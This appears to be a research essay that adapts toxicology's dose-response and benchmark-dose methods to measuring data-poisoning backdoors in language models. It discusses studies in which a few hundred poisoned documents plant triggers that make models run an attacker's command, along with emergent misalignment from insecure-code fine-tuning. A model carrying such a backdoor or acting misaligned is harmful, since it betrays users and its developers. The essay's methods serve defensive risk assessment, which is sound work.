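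A comparison between small and large models also depends on what the researchers held constant. In Hu and colleagues' main experiment, all three sizes of model trained on the same clean and poisoned data, so both the count and the share were constant. Only model size changed, so the rise in ASR with size is good evidence that larger models learned or retained the behaviour better. With the ordinary-text trigger, ASR across the three runs at each size ranged from 0.5% to 30.6% for the smallest model, 24.4% to 83.5% for the middle one and 87.9% to 96.7% for the largest. The ranges for the two smaller models overlap, but the largest model's range lies entirely above both. Models trained without poison never produced the command.

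But developers usually train larger models on more data. With the data fixed, the smallest model received about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest 25. Another set of runs used less compute and was closer to ordinary practice, with 15 billion tokens for the smallest model, 40 billion for the middle one and 100 billion for the largest. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare-string trigger, the final ASRs in these runs were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, from the smallest model to the largest.

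These numbers can't isolate the effect of size. As the models grew, the clean data grew almost sevenfold and the poisoned share fell from 0.07% to 0.01%. A low ASR in the largest model could mean that it was harder to poison, that the extra clean data protected it, or that the result was a fluke, since there was only one run at each size. There are signs that chance played a large part:

- The middle model's 20.8% was higher than any of its three results in the main experiment, which ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%, although those runs used about ten times as many poisoned documents.
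- The largest model had a higher ASR with 2,500 documents (1.4%) than with 50,000 (0.8%), a difference of about six prompts in a thousand.

The experiment that matches how developers train models therefore provides the weakest evidence. A projection from the fixed-corpus result alone would leave out any protection from the additional clean data, while a projection from the growing corpora would depend on three noisy numbers.

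### Choosing the effect

The choice of test prompts can change the measured threshold as much as the choice of dose unit. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned at every mixture up to 90% insecure code. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made the prompts look more like the insecure-code examples. The share of misaligned answers rose to 22.3% with 20% insecure code in the mixture and 25% with 90%.

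If the effect is misalignment on at least 10% of answers, the threshold is above 90% bad data on the standard questions but at or below 20% on the code-like prompts. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern, with rates of 31.2% and 43.3% on the code-like prompts. The result also qualifies the idea that clean data dilutes bad behaviour that has no deliberate trigger. The ordinary chat data suppressed the bad behaviour on prompts that resembled ordinary chat, but features of the bad data became accidental triggers. A developer has to test prompts that resemble the suspected poison before concluding that dilution has worked.

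Measurements inside the model can give yet another threshold. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* tracks an internal pattern of activity that it associates with a misaligned persona. This pattern became active when 5% of the data was incorrect, while the model still scored zero on behavioural tests for misalignment. Toxicologists have a similar choice between counting illnesses and measuring earlier changes in the blood or tissue. The earlier sign gives more warning, but someone has to show that it leads to harm.

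The stage of training matters for the same reason. Hu and colleagues poisoned three 4-billion-parameter models with the ordinary-text trigger. Straight after pretraining, the models' ASRs ranged from 1.3% to 85%, with two below 5%. After post-training, all three were above 87%. Anyone who measured the effect only at the end of pretraining would have judged two of the models nearly harmless. For decisions about a product, the relevant effect is the one in the finished model, and an earlier measurement can stand in for it only if someone has shown how the two are related.

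A yes-or-no definition of installation also requires a cutoff. A high cutoff such as 90% suits an attacker who needs a reliable backdoor, but it suits a defender less well because a model that runs a malicious command one time in ten is already dangerous. Reporting the attack success rate alongside any yes-or-no result lets others apply their own cutoff and choose how large a change to use as the benchmark response when fitting a curve.

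### One try or many

An ASR also depends on how many responses the model gives to each prompt. Hu and colleagues reported both the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 responses and the average success per response.

| Trigger and measure | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, one try | 0.7% | 10.9% | 50.9% |
| Ordinary text, at least one success in 32 | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
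| Rare string, one try | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| Rare string, at least one success in 32 | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

With the ordinary-text trigger, the largest model's success rate is about seven times the smallest model's if any success in 32 tries counts, but more than 70 times if the model gets only one try. The 1.7-billion-parameter model is above a 50% cutoff with 32 tries and below it with one. Someone fitting a trend against model size would therefore get very different slopes from the same responses.

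It is tempting to convert one measure into the other with a formula. If every try on every prompt had the same independent 1.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 tries would be

1 − (1 − 0.018)^32 ≈ 44%

For the largest model with the rare-string trigger, the observed share of prompts that produced the command at least once in 32 tries was 10.5%. The formula fails because the prompts were not equally vulnerable. Among the prompts that ever produced the command, the average success rate was 1.8/10.5, or about 17% per try.

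These figures average three separately trained models, so differences between the models could explain some of the gap. But the gap also appears within a single model. One of the three had a 3.96% success rate per try. At that rate, the formula predicts that 73% of prompts would produce the command at least once, but only 20% did.

Repeating one prompt is therefore different from trying many prompts. If a model has an average success rate of 1.8%, trying 32 randomly chosen prompts once each would produce at least one success about 44% of the time, as the formula predicts. Trying one randomly chosen prompt 32 times would do so far less often. A deployed agent receives different requests from many users, so a developer estimating the chance of at least one incident needs the average rate and the expected number of triggered requests. To find out how many kinds of request are vulnerable, the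 developer needs the rate for each prompt.

### A checklist for stating dose and effect

Researchers can use a threshold in a projection only if they can convert its dose into other units and reproduce its effect. The table lists what to report, with values for the 4-billion-parameter model that Hu and colleagues poisoned with the ordinary-text trigger.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| **Dose** | |
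| Planted behaviour, trigger and type of poison | Running an attacker's command; ordinary-text trigger; the more effective of two document styles |
| Number of different documents and their average length | About 500,000, averaging about 200 tokens |
| Times the model sees each document | Once |
| Share of training tokens, and the total | 0.1% of 100 billion |
| Placement, and number of steps with poison | Random; nearly all of about 122,000 steps |
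| Type of clean data, and whether it grows with the model | Web text; the same amount at every size |
| **Effect** | |
| Outcome and test prompts | The command appears in the response; 995 new requests containing the trigger |
| Same outcome without the trigger | 0% on 300 ordinary command-line requests |
| Stage of training | After supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning |
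| Tries per prompt | 50.9% success on one try; 92.7% of prompts with at least one success in 32 |
| Cutoff for a yes-or-no result | None; ASR reported directly |
| Number of training runs and their range | Three; 87.9% to 96.7% for at least one success in 32 |

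## Estimating the threshold at one model size

Souly and colleagues found that 100 poisoned documents did not install a backdoor during pretraining, but 250 did. In toxicology, 100 would be the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest tested dose with no observed harm, and 250 would be the lowest-observed-adverse-effect level (LOAEL), the lowest tested dose with observed harm. Regulators traditionally started from the NOAEL when setting limits for chemicals. Many now prefer the benchmark dose, which uses the results from every tested dose, and most of their reasons apply to data poisoning too.

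### What three failed runs can rule out

A NOAEL is always one of the tested doses. If Souly and colleagues had tested 10 documents instead of 100, their NOAEL would have been 10, even though the models would have been just as easy to poison.

A more serious fault is that small experiments tend to give higher NOAELs, because they miss more harmful effects. Suppose a dose installs a backdoor in 30% of training runs. An experiment with three runs would produce no backdoor 34% of the time, and the researchers would report a harmful dose as a NOAEL. With ten runs, this would happen only 3% of the time.

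This happens in toxicology. *Use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (Hardy, Benford and colleagues, 2017) calculated how much harm could have gone unnoticed at the no-observed-adverse-effect levels (NOAELs) from earlier evaluations of ten substances. For yes-or-no outcomes such as tumours, the upper limit ranged from about 3% to 30% of animals. In another study, with ten animals per dose, the NOAEL was 450 milligrams per kilogram, but the data could not rule out an effect in 47% of animals at that dose.

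The same calculation works for training runs. If each run has probability p of installing the backdoor, the chance that n independent runs all fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs with 100 documents, all failures | Number of runs | Upper limit on installation probability | What pooling them assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model size with one amount of clean data | 3 | 63% | Nothing |
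| The 600-million-parameter model, all three amounts of clean data | 9 | 28% | Clean data does not matter |
| Every model size and every amount of clean data | 24 | 12% | Neither clean data nor model size matters |

The 12% figure assumes that model size makes no difference, but the purpose of a projection is to find out whether it does. The 13-billion-parameter model had only three runs with 100 documents, so the upper limit on the installation probability for that model alone is 63%. By the same reasoning, three successes in three runs with 250 documents show only that the probability is at least 37%.

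Toxicologists often add a test of statistical significance, which would make matters worse here. With three poisoned runs and three clean ones, a standard exact test gives a p-value of 0.2 when two of the poisoned runs install the backdoor. Someone applying the test strictly could then call the dose a NOAEL even though it backdoored most of the poisoned models. Backdoor researchers rarely need this test, because a clean model almost never runs an attacker's exact command by chance. Even one installation is therefore good evidence of an effect.

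### From a tested dose to a fitted curve

Crump proposed the benchmark dose in 1984, according to *Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), a report by the UK's Committee on Toxicity. In 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency published the first safe dose based on it, for methylmercury. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has recommended the method for chemicals generally since 2009. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) sets out EFSA's current procedure.

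The first step is to decide whether to fit yes-or-no data or continuous data. Yes-or-no data, which toxicologists call quantal, record whether each animal developed a tumour or whether each training run installed a backdoor. Continuous data record an amount, such as body weight, perplexity or attack success rate (ASR).

The second step is to choose the benchmark response, the small change in effect whose dose the analyst wants to find. For yes-or-no data the usual measure is extra risk:

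extra risk = (P(d) − P(0)) / (1 − P(0))

P(d) is the probability of the effect at dose d, and P(0) is its probability with no poison. Dividing by 1 − P(0) leaves out the runs that would have shown the effect anyway. If 20% of clean models favour some company strongly enough to pass the cutoff, an extra risk of 10% means 28% of poisoned models do. When clean models never show the behaviour, extra risk equals P(d).

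EFSA's default for yes-or-no data is an extra risk of 10%, and EPA suggests the same figure for standard reporting. Ten percent is about the smallest increase that most animal studies can detect, and at smaller values the estimated dose depends heavily on which curve the analyst picked. Neither agency considers harming one animal in ten acceptable, so regulators then extrapolate from the estimated dose or add a safety margin.

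For continuous data, EFSA measures change as a percentage of the unexposed average. Its 2017 default was 5%, but its 2022 guidance instead asks experts to decide how large a change matters biologically. EPA suggests measuring the change in standard deviations. EFSA's percentage change works for perplexity but not for an ASR that starts at zero, because a percentage increase from zero is undefined. An absolute change, such as ten percentage points, avoids this problem.

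EFSA's continuous models may also fit attack success rate (ASR) poorly. They assume that results at one dose cluster around a single centre, but near the threshold the model may learn the backdoor almost perfectly in some runs and barely at all in others. It is usually better to classify each run by whether the backdoor was installed and fit a dose-response curve to those yes-or-no results.

The third step is to choose candidate curves. More and colleagues list eight for yes-or-no data. In the formulas below, P₀ is the background probability, β sets the potency and k sets the shape (for most curves, the steepness). Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and G(k, βd) is the cumulative gamma distribution with shape k.

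| Curve | Probability at dose d |
|---|---|
| Exponential, also called Weibull | P₀ + (1 − P₀)·(1 − exp(−β·d^k)) |
| Inverse exponential | P₀ + (1 − P₀)·exp(−β·d^(−k)) |
| Hill, also called log-logistic | P₀ + (1 − P₀)·d^k/(β + d^k) |
| Log-normal | P₀ + (1 − P₀)·Φ(ln β + k·ln d) |
| Gamma | P₀ + (1 − P₀)·G(k, βd) |
| Two-stage | P₀ + (1 − P₀)·(1 − exp(−β·d − k·d²)) |
| Probit | Φ(α + β·d^k), where α sets the background |
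| Logistic | 1/(1 + exp(−α − β·d^k)), where α sets the background |

These formulas are flexible curves that rise with dose and level off at 100%. None of them describes how a chemical causes a tumour or how a model learns a backdoor. Using several reduces the risk that one arbitrary curve determines the result.

Software then fits each curve by finding the parameter values that make the observed results most probable. The benchmark dose (BMD) is the dose at which the fitted curve reaches the benchmark response, so the BMD10 is the dose with an extra risk of 10%. The BMDL and BMDU are the lower and upper limits of an interval for the BMD, normally a 90% interval. Regulators usually start from the BMDL because poor data lower it, which makes the figure more cautious. Poor data have the opposite effect on a NOAEL.

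The benchmark dose can be lower or higher than the NOAEL. In the study with ten animals per dose, the BMDL10 was 171 milligrams per kilogram and the NOAEL was 450. Hardy and colleagues also describe a study of body weight in which the NOAEL was 76 and the BMDL for a 5% loss was 170. The NOAEL there was low mainly because the next dose up was 215, while the fitted curve could give a value between those two doses.

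### A worked example

*SilentCall* doesn't report the data needed to fit a curve, although its 161 fine-tuning runs on one model would make it the natural choice. Its appendix groups the installations by the share of poison and by the amount of clean data, not by the number of poisoned examples. The paper gives no installation probabilities for individual combinations, because four runs are too few to estimate one. The raw counts would have been enough, since fitting a curve doesn't require a good estimate at each dose.

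The numbers below are therefore invented. They describe 48 training runs of one model with one recipe, eight runs at each dose. The last two columns show fitted probabilities from two of EFSA's curves.

| Poisoned documents | Runs | Installations (invented) | Hill curve | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 8 | 0 | 1% | 3% |
| 100 | 8 | 1 | 10% | 12% |
| 200 | 8 | 4 | 50% | 43% |
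| 400 | 8 | 7 | 90% | 90% |
| 800 | 8 | 8 | 99% | 100% |

The no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) depends on what counts as an effect. If any installation counts, the NOAEL is 50 documents. If the installation rate has to differ significantly from the control's, it is 100, because one installation in eight at that dose is not a significant difference. But the data at 100 documents are compatible with an installation probability as high as 47%.

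To fit a curve, set the background at zero and write the log-likelihood, which measures how probable the curve makes the results:

log L = Σ [y·ln P(d) + (n − y)·ln(1 − P(d))]

The sum runs over the poisoned doses, with y installations in n runs at each. The parameter values that make log L largest give these two curves:

Hill: P(d) = d^3.16 / (200^3.16 + d^3.16)

Exponential: P(d) = 1 − exp(−(d/266)^2.06)

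Setting P(d) to 10% and 50% gives the BMD10 and BMD50. To find the BMDL10, the analyst tries lower and lower values for the BMD10, refitting the steepness each time, until log L is 1.35 below its maximum. That drop marks a one-sided 95% limit for a large sample, but the limit is approximate with 40 poisoned runs.

| Curve | BMD10 | BMDL10 | BMD50 | BMDL50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | 100 | 56 | 200 | 151 |
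| Exponential | 89 | 42 | 223 | 165 |
| Average of the two | 95 | 48 | 210 | 156 |

The two curves fit almost equally well, with log-likelihoods of −11.8 and −11.9, so the data give little reason to prefer either. Choosing the Hill curve because it fits slightly better would raise the BMDL10 from 42 to 56 and hide the uncertainty about the curve's shape.

Model averaging keeps both curves. In the Bayesian version, each curve starts with a probability, usually the same for all, and the data raise or lower it. The analyst then combines the curves' distributions of plausible BMDs, weighted by the updated probabilities. Here, a simple approximation based on the best fits gives weights of 53% and 47%, and a BMDL10 of about 48 documents. A full analysis would use all eight curves and average each one over its plausible parameter values.

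The data determine the middle of the curve much better than its lower end. The averaged BMDL50 is about three-quarters of the BMD50, but the BMDL10 is only half the BMD10. A single result also shifts the lower end more. If the one successful run at 100 documents had failed, the Hill curve's BMD10 would have risen from 100 to 128, but its BMD50 only from 200 to 218.

### The dispute over priors

EFSA's move to Bayesian methods in 2022 is still controversial. A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, a probability distribution for the analyst's beliefs about each parameter before seeing the data. The analyst updates the prior with the data to get a posterior distribution. The BMDL is then the dose that the true BMD has a 5% chance of being below. A frequentist analysis uses no prior, and its 95% confidence level is how often the BMDL would fall below the true BMD if the experiment were repeated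 many times.

The best argument for priors is that small experiments often have too little data to estimate the threshold well without them. *A new bayesian framework for dose-response modelling and benchmark dose determination* (Aerts, Kremer and colleagues, 2026) compared EFSA's Bayesian software with Proast, a widely used frequentist program. One of its data sets recorded malformations in rats, with eight observations per dose, which is about the number of runs per dose an ambitious poisoning study might have. The Bayesian interval for the BMD ran from 0.18 to 1.43. Proast's ran from 0.00002 to 0.62, so its upper end was almost 30,000 times its lower end. Proast builds its interval by refitting the curves to simulated data sets, and eight yes-or-no results per dose allow too few different data sets for this to work well.

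However, a narrower interval is only better if it contains the true value often enough. In simulations based on a study of the chemical bisphenol A, the Bayesian BMDL was below the true BMD in 90% of cases, short of the intended 95%. Proast's BMDL was below it in 96%, mostly because its limits were extremely low. In another simulation, where the curve rose very steeply from zero and then flattened, the figures were 77% for the Bayesian method and 73% for Proast. Aerts and colleagues acknowledge that their default priors are "not fully uninformative".

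Part of Proast's poor results also came from a fixed limit in the software, not from frequentist statistics. On the original bisphenol A data, removing that limit gave an interval from 2.5 to 37, proportionally narrower than the Bayesian interval of 6.3 to 148. Two of the four researchers work at EFSA, which uses the Bayesian software, so an independent comparison would be useful.

The agencies also disagree about steepness. When k is below 1, many of the curves have infinite slope at zero dose, which seems biologically implausible, and EPA supports constraints that rule out such shapes. Hardy and colleagues reject the constraint because real data sometimes contradict it and because it can push the BMDL too high. EFSA's Bayesian software uses a compromise, a prior that gives values of k below 1 a 22% probability and excludes values above 5.

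That prior would matter a great deal for Souly and colleagues' results. Every run failed at 100 documents and succeeded at 250, so the data put no upper limit on the steepness. Suppose the 50% point is at 158 documents, halfway between the two doses on a logarithmic scale. A Hill curve with k = 2 then gives a BMD10 of 53, and one with k = 5 gives 102. With only three runs per dose, it is hard to tell these curves apart, so the BMDL would depend mostly on the prior.

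Bayesian methods also let the posterior from one experiment serve as the prior for the next. This is reasonable when repeating an experiment on the same model but dangerous when moving to a larger one, because the small model's threshold would pull the large model's estimate towards it, and the analysis would partly assume the constant count it was supposed to test. It is safer to fit the data from all the model sizes together and check whether each size needs its own BMD. More and colleagues recommend this approach, called covariate analysis, for similar data sets that differ in one respect, such as sex or species.

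According to COT, EPA still prefers to select one well-fitting curve, partly because averaged results are harder to explain. EPA's software now offers Bayesian averaging, but the agency has issued no technical guidance on it. COT recommends using benchmark doses alongside NOAELs, not in place of them. Its members worried about "black box" software and about analysts choosing data sets because they are easy to fit and ignoring messier ones that contain more information.

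Both worries seem reasonable for data poisoning, where nobody has yet checked EFSA's default priors against training runs. The practical answer is to publish the count at every dose, the NOAEL, and the fits with at least two priors. If the BMDL changes little between priors, the choice of prior matters little for that data set. If it changes a lot, more runs will help more than a better prior.

### Many prompts, few runs

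Testing a trained model on another thousand prompts takes far less compute than training another model. Researchers therefore often have thousands of test results from a handful of training runs, and can easily mistake the number of test results for the sample size.

The four *SilentCall* runs that differed only in random seed had ASRs ranging from 23% to 99.7%, with an average of 78%, each measured on 1,000 prompts. Treating all 4,000 results as independent gives a 95% margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points, but this describes only these four models. Treating the four runs as the sample gives a margin of about 59 points, which reflects how another model might turn out if trained the same way.

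Toxicologists face the same problem with litters, because pups from one mother resemble each other. More and colleagues recommend the beta-binomial distribution for this. Applied to poisoning, it lets each run have its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, and then treats the prompts within the run as independent tries at that rate. A correlation ρ measures how much the runs differ, from 0 if they all share one rate to 1 if every run either always succeeds or always fails. With m prompts per run and N results in total, the equivalent number of independent results is

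N / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

For the four runs, ρ is roughly 0.78, so the 4,000 results carry about as much information about the average across runs as five independent results would. Testing 10,000 prompts per model instead of 1,000 would barely change that. Four runs are too few to estimate ρ well, but the conclusion would be similar if ρ were half as large.

The same caution applies to zero counts. *SilentCall* reports no malicious calls in 12,000 trials of clean models, and calculates an upper limit of 0.025% with the rule of three (3 divided by the number of trials). But those trials came from only two trained models. If neither of two clean training runs produces a model that makes malicious calls, the probability that a run does so could still be as high as 78%. Nobody would expect a clean model to invent that exact command, but that expectation is based on what the command is rather than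 on the 12,000 trials.

Extra prompts still help to show whether a run with an ASR near the cutoff really passed it, and which kinds of request are vulnerable. But the precision of an estimated yes-or-no threshold for installation depends mainly on the number of runs.

### Choosing doses, seeds and controls

Showing that a low dose is safe by testing it repeatedly takes many runs. Ruling out an installation probability of 10% or more with 95% confidence takes 29 runs with no successful installation, and ruling out 1% or more takes 299. Fitting a curve across several doses takes fewer runs because results at higher doses help estimate the probability at lower ones, but this works only if the curve has roughly the right shape.

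The most useful doses are those that install the backdoor in some runs but not others. These doses aren't known in advance, so it makes sense to start with single runs at widely spaced doses, for example 25, 100, 400 and 1,600 documents. Most of the remaining runs can then use doses in the range where failures turn into successes, each about 1.5 to 2 times the last. At least one dose should be low enough that the backdoor rarely appears, and at least one high enough that it nearly always does.

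More and colleagues advise using at least four doses, including the control, unless the analyst has good prior information. For a fixed number of animals, Hardy and colleagues favour more doses with fewer animals at each. The same should hold for training runs. Splitting forty runs among ten doses gives a better chance of catching the rise than splitting them among five, even though four runs at one dose give little information on their own. Repeated runs at the same dose still help show how much the seed matters.

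*SilentCall* drew its doses from one shuffled pool, so a larger dose always contained every poisoned example in the smaller ones. This makes doses easier to compare but leaves out variation in which examples an attacker happens to get into the data. Measuring that variation requires each run's seed to randomize the selection and placement of poisoned documents as well as the starting parameters.

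Clean runs show how often the effect appears without poison. A few clean runs are enough if the effect is an exact command. For a general change, such as a preference for one company, the control group should be at least as large as the others, because every calculation of extra risk uses its rate. Another control replaces the poisoned documents with harmless ones of the same length and style. If the harmless documents also change the measured behaviour, the planted association is not the whole cause. All groups should train for the same number of steps.

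Researchers should choose the ASR cutoff, benchmark response, candidate curves and priors before looking at the results. They can report results for other choices afterwards, but the BMDL loses its meaning if they try several and keep the one they like.

### Signs of a bad fit

More and colleagues give four warning signs that a BMDL may be unsuitable as a starting point:

- None of the candidate curves fits the data adequately.
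- The BMD is more than 20 times the BMDL.
- The BMDU is more than 50 times the BMDL.
- The BMD is less than a tenth of the lowest dose tested, apart from the control.

The cutoffs of 20, 50 and 10 are rules of thumb adapted from EPA, and More and colleagues say the cutoffs have no theoretical basis. The invented example passes easily, with a BMD10 that is about twice its BMDL10 and well inside the tested range. The estimate could still be wrong, because a wrong curve can also have a narrow interval.

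Several other signs are worth checking in poisoning experiments:

- Every dose has either no installations or nothing but installations, so the data cannot determine the steepness.
- Curves that fit equally well give very different BMDLs.
- The fitted steepness sits at the edge of what the software allows.
- Changing the prior, the ASR cutoff or a single run moves the BMDL a long way.
- The effect weakens at high doses, while all the candidate curves can only rise.

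An effect that weakens at high doses may be real. In a study of the plant toxin lasiocarpine, rats on the highest dose had fewer tumours, probably because they died too early to develop them. Clarke and colleagues found that a planted behaviour disappeared when poison made up all the training data. According to More and colleagues, an analyst may leave out such a high dose if there is good evidence that something else caused the fall and the analyst discloses this in the report.

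When the interval is too wide, they advise against narrowing it afterwards by raising the benchmark response or adding a stronger prior. They prefer to use the most likely BMD, or failing that the NOAEL or LOAEL, and to publish the wide interval with it. For a poisoning experiment, it is often better to train more models at the doses where the curve is least certain.

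## Estimating effects below the tested doses

Developers usually need to extend a fitted curve to smaller doses and rarer effects than anyone has tested. Toxicologists have argued since about 1960 over how to estimate cancer risks that are too small to observe. Their curves and several of their disagreements also apply to data poisoning.

### Four curves

These are the curves at the centre of the argument, written for an effect that never occurs without the dose:

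| Curve | Probability of the effect at dose d | At very small doses |
|---|---|---|
| One-hit | 1 − exp(−β·d) | Proportional to d |
| Multistage | 1 − exp(−(q₁·d + q₂·d² + … + q_m·d^m)), with no q below zero | Proportional to d if q₁ is above zero |
| Weibull | 1 − exp(−β·d^k) | Proportional to d^k |
| Log-probit | Φ(α + s·log₁₀ d) | Falls faster than any power of d |

The one-hit curve describes a process in which a single event, such as one molecule damaging the DNA of one cell, is enough to cause the effect. In the multistage model, a cell becomes cancerous only after several changes, and the chemical can speed up any of them. The Weibull curve has no particular mechanism behind it, and k sets its steepness. The log-probit curve assumes that each individual has a fixed tolerance and that the logarithms of those tolerances follow a bell curve. Its slope, s, is the number of standard deviations,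 or probits, the curve rises for each tenfold increase in dose.

Suppose that 250 poisoned documents install a backdoor in 10% of training runs. A one-hit curve and a Weibull curve with k = 3 can both pass through that point.

| Poisoned documents | One-hit | Weibull, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 19% | 57% |
| 250 | 10% | 10% |
| 25 | 1.05% | 0.0105% |
| 2.5 | 0.105% | 0.0000105% |

Cutting the dose tenfold divides a small risk by 10 on the one-hit curve and by 1,000 on the Weibull curve. The two risk estimates therefore differ about 100-fold at 25 documents and 10,000-fold at 2.5. A developer who accepts a risk of one in a thousand could tolerate 53 documents if the Weibull curve is right, but only 2.4 if the one-hit curve is.

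Choosing between the two curves by testing low doses directly takes many runs. Even if the one-hit curve were true, it would take 285 runs at 25 documents each to have a 95% chance of seeing even one installation. Testing 500 documents would separate these two curves with far fewer runs. However, other curves can agree across the whole range of tested doses and diverge below it.

### Three curves through the same mice

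Mantel and Bryan (1961), in *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents*, reprinted results from an experiment in which 317 mice each received a single injection of methylcholanthrene, a potent carcinogen, at one of 12 doses. None of the mice on the four lowest doses developed tumours, and all of those on the four highest did. The table shows most of the range in between, with the tumour probabilities given by the best fit of each of three curves.

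| Dose | Mice with tumours | One-hit | Weibull | Log-probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0039 mg | 0 of 19 | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 0.0078 mg | 3 of 17 (18%) | 19% | 12% | 11% |
| 0.0156 mg | 6 of 18 (33%) | 34% | 27% | 33% |
| 0.0312 mg | 13 of 20 (65%) | 57% | 56% | 64% |
| 0.0625 mg | 17 of 21 (81%) | 81% | 88% | 88% |
| **Dose for a risk of 1 in 100 million** | | **4 × 10^-10 mg** | **5 × 10^-8 mg** | **2 × 10^-4 mg** |

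The log-probit curve fits best and the one-hit curve worst, but a standard goodness-of-fit test does not reject any of the curves. Their "safe" doses still differ by a factor of about 450,000. The log-probit curve's "safe" dose is only slightly below the lowest dose in the experiment. None of the 79 mice given that lowest dose developed tumours, but a sample of that size can only rule out a risk above about 4%.

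Mantel and Bryan, of the US National Cancer Institute, thought the usual demand for absolute safety made matters worse. Nobody can demonstrate it, so in practice people accepted 100 tumour-free animals as proof, although that result is compatible with a risk of 4.5%. They proposed setting an acceptable risk instead, and suggested one in 100 million as "virtual safety". Later toxicologists called the corresponding dose the virtually safe dose. Confirming such a low risk directly with 99% confidence would take about 460 million tumour-free mice.

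Their method takes the highest risk that the results allow at the tested dose, with 99% confidence, and extrapolates down from there along a deliberately shallow log-probit curve. They chose a slope of one probit per tenfold change in dose. Ordinary poisons have slopes of 10 to 50 or more, and even virus experiments have slopes of about 2. For 100 tumour-free mice, the calculation goes like this:

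- The upper limit on the risk is 4.5%, which lies 1.695 standard deviations below the middle of the curve.
- A risk of one in 100 million lies 5.612 standard deviations below it.
- The difference is 3.917, so the safe dose is the tested dose divided by 10^3.917, or about 8,300.

Increasing the number of tumour-free mice from 10 to 1,000 would lower the divisor from 190,000 to 1,000. A company that wants a higher limit therefore has a reason to run a bigger experiment, whereas using a no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) to set the limit tends to favour a smaller one.

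The same arithmetic applies to training runs. Pooling all 24 of Souly and colleagues' failed runs with 100 poisoned documents gives a 99% upper limit of 17% on the chance of installation. For an acceptable risk of one in a thousand, the method gives a safe dose of 0.7 documents. Raising the safe dose to 10 documents would take about 250 consecutive failed runs.

Even this method is not cautious if the one-hit curve is right. For methylcholanthrene it gives a dose of 9 × 10^-8 mg, about 240 times the one-hit answer, because every log-probit curve drops below every straight line at low enough doses. Other toxicologists rejected statistical extrapolation. Weil (1972) pointed out that the slope changes with an animal's strain, sex, age and diet, and preferred to divide the lowest harmful dose by a large fixed number, such as 5,000 for cancer.

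### Twenty-four thousand mice

In the 1970s, the US National Center for Toxicological Research tried to settle the shape of the curve with a much bigger experiment, the ED01 study, named after the dose that gives 1% of animals a tumour. The study used about 24,000 female mice. Their food contained a known carcinogen, 2-acetylaminofluorene (2-AAF), at 30, 35, 45, 60, 75, 100 or 150 parts per million, except for a control group that ate clean food.

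The study's highest dose was only five times its lowest, because measuring an effect of around 1% took too many animals to also cover a wide range of doses. Estimating the effect of a thousandth of the lowest dose still required extrapolation. *Estimating 'safe' levels, a hazardous undertaking*, a paper from the same period, called such "mega-mouse" experiments at very low doses futile.

The study did show that one chemical can have differently shaped dose-response curves for two types of tumour in the same animals. Liver tumours increased roughly in a straight line with dose, while bladder tumours stayed rare until somewhere above 60 parts per million and then rose steeply. Time mattered too, since most liver tumours appeared late in life, and Farmer, Kodell and colleagues (1980) fitted separate log-probit curves to the mice at different ages.

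*Relationship of DNA adducts derived from 2-acetylaminofluorene to cell proliferation* (1995) relates the difference to how the chemical acts in each organ. 2-AAF binds to DNA in both, roughly in proportion to dose. In the bladder, high doses also make cells divide faster, and tumours become common only when DNA binding and faster division occur together.

A Society of Toxicology task force suspected that small doses of 2-AAF protected the mice against bladder tumours. The study's defenders replied that the task force's model predicted too many tumours in the control mice, which would make the low-dose groups look unusually healthy.

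Later giant experiments also gave differing results. A review for the UK's Food Standards Agency covers one in rats and one in trout. Liver tumours from two nitrosamines stayed roughly proportional to dose in the rats at the lowest doses tested, but liver tumours from a different carcinogen in the trout fell faster than a straight line would predict as the dose decreased.

### From one curve for everything to mode of action

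A theoretical argument for straight lines came from Crump, Hoel and colleagues (1976). They supposed that a chemical adds to a process already causing some cancers, as if everyone had already received a dose b. If F is the probability of cancer at a given total dose, then for a small extra dose d:

F(b + d) − F(b) ≈ F′(b)·d

The added risk is then proportional to the added dose for almost any smooth curve, however steep. If the background is equivalent to 50 poisoned documents, adding 2.5 documents on the Weibull curve above, with k = 3, raises the risk by about 0.013%, more than a thousand times the increase with no background. For multistage models, Crump and colleagues showed that a straight line is accurate as long as the extra risk is smaller than the background risk.

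The US Environmental Protection Agency's standard method always produced a straight line at small doses. *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (1986) favoured the linearised multistage procedure, which fits the multistage model and then replaces the linear coefficient, q₁, with its 95% upper confidence limit, q₁*. At small doses, the upper limit on the risk is q₁* times the dose. Even when the best fit has q₁ = 0, q₁* is above zero because a slightly positive value usually fits almost as well.

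EPA's *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005) divides the estimate into two steps. The assessor first fits a curve to the observed data and picks a point of departure near the low end of the observed range, usually the lower limit on a benchmark dose. The assessor then extrapolates below that point, using a method that depends on the mode of action, the chain of events through which the substance causes cancer.

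- A straight line from the point of departure to zero applies if the substance directly mutates DNA. It also applies if people's existing exposure already puts them on the rising, roughly linear part of the curve.
- A reference dose applies if the mode of action is known to be nonlinear. This is a limit that assessors set by dividing the point of departure by safety factors, without estimating the risk below it.
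- The straight line is also the default if the mode of action is unknown, because EPA considers it generally protective of health.

EPA does not require proof of a true threshold, because experiments can hardly distinguish one from a curve that is very low but not zero. It also allows assessors to present more than one extrapolation when each has good biological support.

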